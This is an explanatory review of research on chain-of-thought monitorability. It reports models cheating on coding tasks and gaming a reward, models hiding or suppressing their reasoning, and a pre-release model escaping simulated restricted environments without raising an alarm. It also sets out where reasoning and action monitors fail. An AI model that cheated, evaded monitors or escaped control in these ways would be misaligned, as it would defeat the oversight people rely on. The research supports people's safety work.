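Anwar and colleagues argue that developers can train models to be easier to monitor without telling them what the monitor looks for. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For a prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with reasoning z and output o of length L. The reward for one attempt is

(1/L) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ π(o | x, z_k))],

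where π is the probability that the model gives to the output and the sum runs over the reasoning from all n attempts. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average is 0.275, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.275) = 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which output was coming.

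When the researchers added this reward during training, the Python model gradually stopped cheating, even though the monitor's verdict still counted. They also used a version of the reward, without a monitor, to retrain the model that had cheated on 86.3% of tasks.

| Model | Tasks where it cheated | Cheating the monitor caught | Other answers wrongly flagged | Undetected cheating, as a share of all answers |
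|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Retrained to write longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 62% |
| Retrained to write informative reasoning | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The large fall in the last column came mainly from the model cheating less, although the researchers hadn't directly rewarded that. They found that the model already tended to write correct code after certain kinds of reasoning, and the retraining made it reason in those ways more often. The second row rules out the simpler explanation that longer reasoning gives a monitor more information.

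This reward is also a judge, so a model can try to game it. When the researchers described the scoring to another model, the share of its reasoning that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26% with one description and 55% with another, but its scores rose only slightly. The researchers haven't yet shown that the improvements last through further ordinary training.

Yan and Hewitt instead showed a language model examples of high- and low-reward outputs from a training run and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then restarted training and included the best description in half of the attempts. The new models still cheated 79% of the time, but the cheating was usually explicit in their reasoning, and the share that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. For developers, the description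 may be the most useful result, because a sentence such as "favors the response authored by Gemini" identifies a fault in the reward that they can then fix.

### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

A developer needs to know whether a model's reasoning is informative before relying on a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The leading models of late 2025 did well on both. However, legible reasoning can still be incomplete. After training against a monitor, Anwar and colleagues' Python model scored 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 1.7 for coverage.

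Other tests measure whether a model could hide its reasoning if it tried. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while obeying rules about their reasoning, such as discussing genetics without using the word "chromosome". The researchers' summary, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. OpenAI published the findings in March 2026 as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

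In December 2026, however, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's tests of new models before release showed many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models had managed at most six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

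AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards tried to escape from simulated restricted environments. In the weakest of these environments, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs where the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across the tests. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results show that watching actions alone is an unreliable fallback, though not whether reading the model's reasoning would have helped.

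### How long the reasoning will stay informative

OpenAI itself has become more pessimistic since March. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, the company expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The study finds that models do more without written reasoning when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Developers are unlikely to give up lower perplexity because it is one of the main things they want from that training. The study also finds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their reasoning, whereas the March study found that this control decreased with more reinforcement learning. Both could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

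draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and adds that changes in architecture can strengthen the effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token. If so, it can take more steps before it needs the page, and the argument from necessity weakens. In September, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, safety researchers said that Astra reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author of the 2025 position paper, which had asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and to take them into account when deciding whether to release a model.

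Models still tend to reveal their reasoning by default, and developers may be able to train them to keep doing so. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that its Gemini 4 Argon model generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Such a model is still worth monitoring, although models with something to hide may be the ones that suppress their reasoning.

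How much this matters depends on the misbehaviour. An attack that takes days of planning requires far more work than a 40-minute problem, so a model would probably still have to write down intermediate steps that a monitor could read. Deciding to leave a bug in a program, or to fit the code to the visible tests, may take no written reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning are therefore likely to stop catching small acts of cheating well before they stop catching long plans, and finding no small acts of cheating would be weak evidence that the model isn't cheating or planning an attack.
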